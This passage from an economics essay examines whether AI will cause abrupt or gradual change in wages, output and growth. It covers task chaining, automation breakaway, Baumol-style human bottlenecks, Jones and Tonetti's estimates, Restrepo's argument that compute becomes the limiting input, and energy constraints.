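Evidence on ordinary office work suggests that models improve more gradually than Cunningham's pattern implies. Mertens and colleagues found that models mostly improve at everything together ("rising tides"), rather than going from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding ("crashing waves"). When a task would take a person ten times as long, the models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 to 70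 per cent between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

Both findings can be true. A model may succeed or fail at a particular report regardless of how much the buyer spends, while the share of reports it succeeds at rises slowly. The average cost of an accepted report then falls smoothly. But Mertens and colleagues tested self-contained text tasks, and METR finds that success rates fall much more steeply with task length in software. Abrupt changes are therefore more plausible for long projects than for short pieces of writing.

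### How smooth progress can reorganise a firm abruptly

Firms' use of AI may jump even if models improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final result. A longer chain saves the firm more checking but is more likely to contain an error.

Suppose a job has three steps, each of which costs $10 if a person does it, and checking costs $12 however long the chain is. AI is never worth using for one step alone, because the check costs more than the step. If AI does all three steps and succeeds at each with probability p, the expected cost is

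$12 / p³

ignoring the cost of running the model. This is less than the human cost of $30 once p exceeds about 74 per cent. At 73 per cent the firm uses no AI at all, and at 74 per cent AI does the whole job. Years of improvement might have no visible effect before one small improvement changes everything.

Because the firm switches when the two costs are equal, it saves almost nothing at first. It still pays for nearly as much human time as before, but people now check the work instead of doing it. When p reaches 90 per cent, the job costs about $16.

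Demirer and colleagues find signs of such chains in data on how people use AI. The steps that AI does tend to be next to one another, and AI is more likely to do a given step in jobs where it also does the neighbouring ones. For most occupations they had to use a language model to order the steps, but the clustering also appears in business processes whose steps were ordered by practitioners.

The economy could change gradually even if each firm changes suddenly, because firms with different wages, checking costs and sequences of work would switch at different times, as large and small telephone exchanges did. Many firms would switch at about the same time only if one release improved AI enough to carry them past their thresholds.

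### When people have to build the AI

The need for workers to build the AI also affects how fast the change happens. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. AI can replace substitutable workers, such as routine coders, who can also help build it. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI and are also useful elsewhere. Everyone else, such as nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

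If substitutable workers can build AI by themselves, the switch happens all at once. As soon as one of them can produce more than one person's worth of AI work, they all move from their old jobs to building AI. The move does not disrupt relative wages, because every group's pay then rises in line with output.

If building AI also requires complementary workers, the economy goes through a transition phase between a lower and an upper bound. Below the lower bound, AI isn't productive enough to be worth building. Between the bounds, more and more workers, both complementary and substitutable, move into the AI industry. Above the upper bound, AI has taken over all the substitutable workers' tasks outside that industry.

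Jackson and Kanik illustrate this with three groups of equal size and assume that both kinds of worker are equally important in building AI. Solving their equations for the start and end of the phase gives the following results, with starting output and wages set to 100.

| | Start of the phase | End of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI productivity | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Wage of substitutable workers | 100 | 55 |
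| Wage of complementary workers | 100 | 165 |
| Wage of everyone else | 100 | 110 |

After the phase ends, substitutable workers' wages rise with output again, but AI productivity has to increase another sixfold before their wages are back where they started. If these workers cannot help build AI at all, the phase never ends and their wages keep falling.

Output, by contrast, grows very slowly at first. A 1 per cent improvement in AI raises output by 1 per cent multiplied by AI's share of total spending, which is zero at the start of the phase. Jackson and Kanik thus reach a result much like Jones and Tonetti's, but in a different way. They also find that a monopoly supplier of AI would slow the transition by charging more.

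The phase is longer when complementary workers account for more of the input to building AI. In the illustration they account for half, and AI productivity has to rise by 73 per cent to get from one end of the phase to the other. If they accounted for a tenth, a rise of 2 per cent would be enough. The switch would be much more sudden, but the pay gap between the two groups at the end would be 22 per cent instead of threefold. A sudden change in who does the work can therefore damage wages less than a slow one. The production formula leaves out AI that helps to build AI, which developers now use and which could also shorten the phase.

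### When "tipping point" is the right name

A tipping point is usually a point past which a change keeps itself going, so steepness alone is not enough. A single price crossing does not qualify, because it can reverse. Korinek and Suh's threshold doesn't necessarily qualify either, because the economy crosses it and later returns in their "bout of automation" scenario.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes a better candidate, called automation breakaway. Further automation needs investment, which is partly funded by workers' savings, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can undermine its own funding. Breakaway occurs when the savings of those who own capital and AI are enough to pay for continued automation.

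Suppose output is 100 and continued automation needs an investment of 20 a year. Owners receive 40 and save 40 per cent of it, which is 16. Workers receive 60 and save 10 per cent, which is 6. Together they save enough, but the owners alone don't. If the owners' share of income rises to 55 per cent, they save 22 and can fund the investment without the workers' savings. Even if output fell to 95, the owners would save 20.9, which is still enough. Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can strengthen breakaway in this way even while it lowers output.

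This can be called a "tipping point" if the owners' savings keep up with the cost of each further stage of automation, a condition Edhan and Hellman treat separately. They assume each group saves a fixed fraction of its income, so a change in how much owners spend could move the point or even reverse it. Wages could rise or fall after breakaway. If AI and people are weak enough substitutes, more AI raises labour income while also making owners better able to finance automation.

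A claim about a tipping point should therefore specify what tips. Wages can change sharply because they depend on scarcity, and a group of workers can stop being scarce very quickly. Output is less likely to jump. A new machine cannot reduce what an efficient economy can produce, because firms can keep their old methods, and the immediate gain is limited to the cost it saves. If an algorithm does a task for 3 per cent of the human price, and that task accounts for 1 per cent of all spending, output rises by roughly 1 per cent once the displaced workers have found equally valuable work, though their wages could fall by far more.

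The growth rate of output can change sharply if machines come to produce more machines, as it does in Hanson's model. Even then, the level of output would be nearly the same the day after the change as the day before, and it might take years of data to distinguish the new growth rate from an ordinary boom.

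## The case that human tasks remain the bottleneck

Many economists expect people to remain the limiting input as long as some essential tasks need them, however cheap machine thinking becomes. Human work would then hold back the whole economy the way inspection held back the insurance office.

The argument goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They suggest that growth is limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

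In their model, machines do a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, and income divides as follows:

capital's share / labour's share = (β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (L / K)^((1 − σ)/σ)

More automation raises capital's share of income, but more capital lowers it, because whatever machines make becomes cheap. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, machines do half the tasks and there are 2 units of capital for each unit of labour. Labour then earns two-thirds of income. If machines did 90 per cent of the tasks, labour would still earn two-thirds with 162 units of capital for each unit of labour.

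Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up with almost no tasks left but still earn about two-thirds of all income, so by the 1 per cent test labour limits output throughout. They note in a footnote that capital's share can instead go to 100 per cent if automation is fast enough relative to investment, which is the race between the two that Korinek and Suh describe.

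Complementary tasks also make it harder for growth to explode. If σ is exactly 1 and new ideas raise output enough, growth can explode when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, but if σ is below 1, machines have to do every task before growth can explode.

American history is at least consistent with human tasks remaining the bottleneck. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an essay by Charles Jones, one of the economists behind this line of work. Jones writes that average income kept growing at about 2 per cent a year over the past 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

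### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the bottleneck. They start from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain, and split its growth in two:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement. The machines' lead is how much faster machines get better at their tasks than people do at theirs. In American private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. The baseline was at most −0.1 per cent a year, so the growth came from the machines' lead.

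They then ask how much growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but firms had never used them for new tasks.

| Industry | Automation frozen in | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead, in percentage points | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
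| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are minimum estimates. The loss is largest for private business as a whole mainly because the freeze begins 37 years earlier than in most of the individual industries.

By their measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950. If automation had stopped there, those tasks would have kept getting cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023 instead of rising to 42 per cent. Better machines would then have hardly affected total output.

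This implies that AI will add little by continuing to improve at the tasks it already does. But the same result also implies that human bottlenecks have disappeared one after another over the past 70 years, so it doesn't clearly count against the thesis.

### How much rests on ChatGPT

No statistical agency counts the tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate automation. For each industry, they asked it to list about a hundred essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade, and averaged the answers.

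For private business, the automated share rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. This means that firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and that rate goes straight into the calculation of the baseline:

baseline ≤ 2.3 − 1.7 / (1 − σ)

The 2.3 per cent is yearly growth in output per unit of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income. With σ at 0.3, the result is −0.1. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the baseline could be as high as 1.1 per cent, or nearly all of TFP growth, and the machines' minimum lead would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. The 87 per cent also rises with σ, from 57 per cent when σ is 0.1 to 134 per cent when it is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen without new automation.

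The rate could be wrong. Every task counts equally, so splitting "engine assembly" into five tasks would change the average. The list leaves out kinds of work that people have taken up since 1950, which Jones and Tonetti treat as new ways of doing old tasks. This omission probably makes automation look faster than it was. The published instructions for the car industry also tell ChatGPT to consider the "fraction of farms" that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the agricultural version.

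In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change, which they did by March. In the January version, freezing automation removed "essentially all" TFP growth, and the machines' lead was at least 5 percentage points, compared with 3 in March. The mechanism seems sound, but the 87 per cent figure should carry little weight until someone measures automation another way.

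### Unlimited software, unlimited thinking

Jones and Tonetti also work out what would happen if machines did some set of tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all spending, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, and people could do about a third of GDP's worth of work at a computer.

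| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones often gives the gain in the software example as 2 per cent, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5. With the value he and Tonetti prefer, 0.3, the gain is less than half as large. Conversable Economist reports a version from the published essay in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19 per cent. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

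The cognitive example assumes that the people who used to do the thinking, a large part of the workforce, do nothing useful afterwards. If they all took up the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double, and with σ at 0.3 the gain would be about 48 per cent instead of 19. The higher figure is generous, since accountants might make poor electricians. Neither figure allows for new investment.

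Some of the evidence for a low σ comes from computing itself. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, its share of income should have risen sharply. In American private business, the share paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. That is what we would expect if σ is below 1 and computing becomes plentiful faster than people find new tasks for it. But the series comes from statistics published in 2024, so it misses most of the recent spending on AI chips.

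Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of many such studies finds 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates probably overstate σ between tasks, because firms can also substitute capital for labour by automating new tasks.

### Two simulated futures

To project into the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the slow case, machines improve relative to people at the rate they have in private business since 1950. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

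In the slow case, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with steady growth of 2 per cent. In the fast case, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy could do this, so the date really marks where the model breaks down.)

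These projections are still changing. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that in February they expected a 75-year delay before explosive growth. By March they had a fast case in which it arrives in less than half that time. The slides for Jones's May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise growth in the slow case by about a tenth of a percentage point and show it reaching 13 per cent a year by 2040 in the fast case.

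Neither case is quite a forecast. The fast one starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual long-run rate, and Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes. The slow one has an odd feature of its own. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth eventually settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas and automation. With n at 1 per cent and Φ at 0.95, the answer is 19 per cent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. If Φ were 0.9, it would be 9 per cent. At 1 or above, growth explodes, and the January version had Φ above 1. So quite small revisions can change the distant future of this model completely while the next few decades stay much the same.

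Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, labour's share rises to 100 per cent and growth falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. In the slow case, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so during that time we couldn't tell from growth statistics which one we were on.

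Even a permanent human bottleneck leaves room for a lot of growth. Suppose the human share of tasks falls from 19 per cent to 5 per cent and stays there, while machines do the rest in unlimited quantities. If everyone works on the remaining tasks, income in the model rises to more than eight times its 2023 level, about as much as it would after a century of growth at 2 per cent a year.

### Replies from people who expect faster change

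*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) is a reply to the January version, written before the fast case appeared. Dominic Coey observes that a growth economist would have recognised all the model's building blocks ten years ago. He thinks the model is a very reasonable way to account for past automation, but he doubts it will persuade anyone who expects AI to break with the past, because its parameters come from before the break.

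His best point is that no one in the model can aim research at a bottleneck, because a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in the same proportion. In reality, if dementia care were holding back the whole economy, whoever automated it would make a fortune. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, describes a similar force. In its model, machines improve by collecting data as they work. When tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks with the least data, because those are the scarce ones. Machines therefore catch up where they are worst, and automation continues until it covers every task.

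Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. This helps less than it seems to, because capital in the model can already replace labour completely at any task where it is productive enough. Digital workers would remove the bottleneck only if they could do the tasks that other machines can't, and whether they could is the point in dispute. His remaining suggestions, including AI that speeds up AI research specifically, would probably raise growth, but he acknowledges that he has not modelled them.

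The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes its input values. Its July 2026 post, a reply to a still later version with σ at 0.2, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because of robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

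Much of the support for that date comes from extrapolating METR's time horizons to physical work. But horizons were far shorter even for visual computer use, so ability may not carry over evenly to physical tasks. The objection that the data are old is stronger, because the industry figures end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from today's agents.

The post also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. That is right about whether people are the limiting input, but if energy or some other input then runs short, σ still determines how strongly that shortage limits growth.

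### The facts in dispute

These replies do not refute the logic of the objection. But if the last tasks are automated, the objection implies only a delay in the second step of the thesis. In Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case, capital ends up earning all income. Restrepo goes further and derives conditions under which every bottleneck task is eventually automated.

The size of σ matters most while many tasks still need people. In the simple example, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 per cent if σ is 0.3 and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The available estimates point towards the lower end, though they predate cheap machine thinking. Using a single σ for all tasks is also a simplification, since some tasks surely have better substitutes than others.

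The timing depends more on how quickly the last tasks are automated. If firms keep automating 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year, today's 19 per cent will shrink to about 8 per cent in fifty years. At the computer industry's 4.2 per cent a year, it would shrink to just over 2 per cent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

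Part of that disagreement may be about whether firms can reorganise production to need fewer of the missing tasks. Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks is fixed and every task on it is essential, but a real firm can sometimes drop one. The insurance office from the earlier example could pay half its claims without inspecting the damage and accept some fraud. Its output would then rise as much as if it had doubled its inspectors. AT&T did something similar when it got callers to dial for themselves.

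Such changes can be slow to start. *Workflows and Automation* points out that workers often learn from one task how to do the next, so a firm may leave them a task that a machine could do to keep them good at the ones it can't. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more. If a lot of work is like this, the small effects of AI so far are a weaker guide to its later effects than they would be if the trend were steady.

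Reorganisation within a job can favour the worker for a long time. Cavaglioni (2026), in *Notable AI Research Papers*, summarises a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which people spend the time that machines save them on their remaining tasks, and their income can rise as those tasks become more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them, with higher pay, because they do much more than read scans. Jones expects the opposite for drivers, since a self-driving car leaves them no other tasks. Many office jobs may end up in between, with people mainly checking what machines have done, and that checking could be the last human bottleneck.

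## Computing power as the new limiting input

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo concludes that compute would limit output if machines eventually learned to do every task the economy depends on, including the checking.

### Two premises and two kinds of work

His first premise is that developers find a way to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. If a machine needs α units of compute to do one unit of a task, then

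amount of the task done = people's work + compute / α

For a task that no machine can do, α is infinite. The premise is that every α eventually becomes finite, though it may stay so large that people remain cheaper. Restrepo applies this even to therapy. An AI therapist might lack the human touch but make up for it by being available at any hour and knowing the patient thoroughly. For physical work, he assumes that computers can operate the necessary machines.

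The second premise is that total compute, Q, grows without limit. He cites estimates that the world's computing capacity grew from 10^15 operations a second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007, and that 10^54 might be possible in the very long run.

He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless either the amount of that work or its marginal product also grows forever. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while both its amount and its marginal product stay limited. He suggests crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples, and adds that academic economics may be one too.

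### From multiplying to adding

An insurance office with 100 workers shows how the economy changes. Its output is the square root of the product of calculation and inspection, so σ is 1 and both tasks are bottlenecks. A person can do one unit of either task. A machine needs 1 unit of compute for a unit of calculation and 100 for a unit of inspection. The algorithms for both already exist.

| Compute | Who does the inspection | Output | Wage | Labour share |
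|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2,500 | People | 500 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | People | 1,000 | 5 | 50% |
| 40,000 | People and machines | 2,500 | 5 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly all machines | 50,500 | 5 | 1% |

In the second and third rows, machines do all the calculation and people do all the inspection, so

output = √(compute × people)

Labour and compute multiply each other, and every increase in compute makes workers more valuable. At 10,000 units of compute, inspection by machine costs the same as inspection by a person. After that, the office uses machines for both tasks, and

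output = 0.05 × (compute + 100 × people)

A worker who inspects damage now saves the office 100 units of compute, which can produce 5 units of output elsewhere, so the worker adds only 5 units, however much compute the office has. Restrepo proves that the same change happens with any production formula in which doubling all the work doubles output. Once machines do part of every task, we can convert each person's work into the compute it saves and add everything up.

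In the long run, output therefore grows as fast as compute. σ no longer affects growth, because compute can expand every bottleneck task at once. By the 1 per cent test, compute becomes the office's limiting input as soon as machines start inspecting.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect wages

People in this office have a comparative advantage in inspection, and from the second row on, they do nothing else. But with 40,000 units of compute, the best plan calls for 250 units of inspection, and 100 people can do only 100. Machines do the other 150, and their cost sets the price of all inspection.

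This may seem to contradict Ricardo's principle that trading partners gain by specialising. Restrepo replies that only one of the two countries has to specialise in Ricardo's example. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs determine their relative price. Compute corresponds to the larger country in Restrepo's model.

Some supplementary work can be left entirely to people, but their wages for it won't keep rising. If their pay rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace them, firms would automate the work. This cap on pay applies to all workers and stays fixed while output grows, so the labour share falls towards zero.

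Wages level off here instead of falling as they do in Hanson's model, because production has no fixed input. It needs only work, and compute can do all of it.

He also proves that total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced goods as they did before AGI. If they produced more there than they earned outside, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least as much outside as they would produce in the zone. In the example, a worker would produce 0.5 in the zone and earns 5 outside it.

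This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. Suppose the algorithm for inspection arrives late, when the office already has 90,000 units of compute. Output rises from 3,000 to 5,000, but the wage falls from 15 to 5. Workers can't get their old wage back by moving to a zone with the old methods, because each would need 900 units of compute, which now rent for 45 in total, to produce 30 units of output. A shortage of land or energy could undermine the argument in a similar way. The proof also covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

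### When machine thinking would outweigh human thinking

Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power, from 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, to show how small labour's share could become. The same estimates indicate roughly when the world's AI chips would match the computing power of all human brains combined.

The usual unit for AI compute is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest data centres had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27 per cent of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100s, or 9 × 10^22 operations a second, nearly ninety times the figure Restrepo used.

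The total may be somewhat lower. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times a year, which would bring the total to about 32 million by mid-2026. Growth at that pace would make up the difference in only about four months.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the amount of new AI compute sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. The total has been growing at nearly the same rate. The table assumes eight billion people and starts from 44 million H100s in July 2026. The second column assumes a rent of $2.50 an hour for an H100, close to recent prices.

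| Operations a second per brain | Rent for one brain's worth of compute | Chips match all brains if compute doubles every nine months | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $1.25 an hour | 2031 | 2039 |
| 10^16 | $12.50 an hour | 2033 | 2046 |
| 10^17 | $125 an hour | 2036 | 2052 |
| 10^18 | $1,250 an hour | 2038 | 2059 |

With a nine-month doubling time, a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power delays each date by about two and a half years. Counting only the hours that people work would make each date earlier by about as much. If chips achieve only a third of their theoretical speed, each date is a little over a year later.

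If machines could do all bottleneck work by the date in the table, labour's share of income would be at most half on that date and under 1 per cent five years later. Matching the brain's operations would not have this effect without the right algorithms.

The brain figures are also only a stand-in for α, the compute a machine needs. Solving a one-to-two-hour software task with GPT-5 typically cost $1.29, enough to rent an H100 for about half an hour. For those tasks, α seems to be no higher than the lowest brain estimate. But AI is unusually good at software, and the wage cap depends on the task where replacing a worker takes the most compute.

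### What makes compute grow

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and recent data show that the rate can vary widely. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, though the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Emberson estimated earlier, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

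Counting operations may understate what newer chips can do, since Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Even so, Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Compute can therefore limit AI companies long before it limits the whole economy.

The bigger problem is paying for the compute. If chips give about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, buying 2.5 times as much compute each year requires about 68 per cent more spending annually. Suppose this spending is now 1 per cent of world output, which grows by 3 per cent a year. Spending would reach about 11 per cent of output by the 2031 date in the table, 36 per cent by the 2033 date, and more than 100 per cent by the 2036 date. The later dates in the nine-month column are therefore impossible unless AI first makes the economy grow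 much faster or chips get cheaper more quickly.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this connection. A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, chip factories, data centres and research into better hardware and software. More compute lets machines do a larger share of tasks and provides more digital workers to do them. That raises output, which pays for more compute.

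This loop slows down because building quickly costs extra, the tasks left to people can hold back the others, and hardware efficiency has a limit. The planner in the basic version of *GATE* knows how AI will develop, but an optional setting adds the uncertainty that real investors face. The model leaves out data shortages and technological progress unrelated to AI, so it is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting dates.

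A simpler calculation shows what happens if we add investment to Restrepo's long-run economy, where nearly all output comes from compute:

growth of compute = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of compute − wear

Suppose a dollar's worth of compute produces 60 cents of output a year, owners invest half of all output in compute, and a fifth of the chips wear out each year. Compute and output then both grow by 10 per cent a year. If better chips double the output per dollar, growth rises to 40 per cent. Growth is therefore steady only if the price of compute stops falling, and accelerates if the price keeps falling.

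### AI that improves AI

Better algorithms could also speed up growth, because they get more from the same chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. In their model, that happens if

return to research × boost to research from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

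Each term is an elasticity, the percentage response to a 1 per cent change. Estimates from past data are about 1 for the first term and about 6.5 for the third, so the second has to exceed 0.15. In practice, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over a rise of about 16 points in the index. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the loop is probably less than 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be. But they also see signs that the loop is getting stronger.

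Compute can also limit this loop. AI researchers need it for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Many past improvements in algorithms also worked best in very large training runs. If that continues, a better algorithm may help little until developers have enough compute to use it.

The 9 per cent comparison leaves out the money that better AI earns. Some of that money buys compute and data for training, and some buys compute for research, which adds two feedback loops to the research loop. Acceleration requires the three loops to add up to more than 1, so if the research loop is at 0.6, the other two need to supply more than 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate these two loops, partly because they expect them to work more slowly.

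### Why Restrepo finds no explosion

Restrepo also considers an economy that uses part of its compute for research. Let Z be the level of technology and β a measure of how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances:

growth of Z = research effort / Z^β

For Z to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to grow β times as fast as Z. Once machines do all the research, that effort grows at the same rate as compute, g, so technology grows at g/β. Output depends on technology multiplied by compute, so its growth rate is

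g(1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 10 per cent a year, output grows by 15 per cent a year when β is 2 and by 30 per cent when β is 0.5. Growth can continue even if the population shrinks, because the economy no longer needs people to find new ideas.

The growth rate stays constant as long as g does, however small β is. Restrepo concludes that AGI doesn't necessarily cause explosive growth, because that would require compute to grow explosively too.

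But that conclusion depends on fixing g in advance. If owners invest a constant share of output in compute, better technology lets them buy compute faster, and the extra compute improves technology further. Adding this loop to his equations makes output infinite in a finite time, even if the price of compute stays constant. A real economy would run into some other limit first. So his result shows that automated research doesn't cause an explosion by itself, but doesn't rule one out when owners invest output in compute.

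### The objection from physical work

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, disputes the first premise. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as seeing, walking and handling objects, are hard for machines. Bara argues that physical tasks may need so much computation that people keep doing them for a very long time, or forever if α is infinite for some essential task.

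His example has one thinking task and one physical task, each with half the weight in output. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 operations for the thinking task and 10^21 for the physical one. Compute starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22 per cent annually. Machines take over the thinking task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. Between those two points, labour keeps half of all income.

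These dates contain a unit error. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI compute at 10^22 operations a *second*, or about 3 × 10^29 a year. The example also has only about half a million workers, while the world has about 3.5 billion. The table corrects one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Years until machines take over the physical task |
|---|---|
| As published | 92 |
| With 10^22 operations a second | 6 |
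| Also with 3.5 billion workers | 50 |
| Also with compute growing 2.5-fold a year | 11 |

With the corrected amount of compute and Bara's other figures, machines would already have enough compute to do all the thinking, but his estimate of how much thinking requires is probably much too low. The money spent on the GPT-5 runs would buy roughly 10^18 operations for each hour of human work they replaced if chips ran at full speed, which they rarely do. At that rate, physical work would need closer to a thousand times as much compute as thinking than the ten million times in his example.

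If some essential physical task stays impossible for machines, the objection doesn't depend on these numbers. In Bara's example, people would then permanently keep half of all income, and output would grow only half as fast as compute if neither the number of workers nor their productivity increased. Both results assume σ is exactly 1. With a lower σ, labour's share would rise towards 100 per cent, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model when some tasks always need people.

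No task seems likely to remain impossible for machines forever, since the human body already does the work with a modest amount of energy. A long delay is more plausible, but computation may not be the main cause. A robot that replaces a builder also needs motors, metal and electricity, and making more chips doesn't supply any of them.

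## Energy, materials, land and human checking as limits

Besides computing power, the candidates for the next limiting input include electricity, materials, land and people's time for checking.

When an input limits the economy, three signs should appear: its price rises relative to other prices, its owners receive a growing share of income, and other inputs go unused for lack of it. These signs can mislead if they are brief. A high price encourages industry to make more of any input it can reproduce, which brings the price down, but the price of a fixed factor, such as land, can stay high or keep rising.

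Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, and suggest that matter or energy may be the ultimate scarce resource.

### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). That was a little over 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and 17 per cent more than the year before. Use by data centres built for AI grew by 50 per cent in 2025. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

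Getting the power to a new building is harder than generating it. The IEA gives these waiting times:

| Item | Wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |
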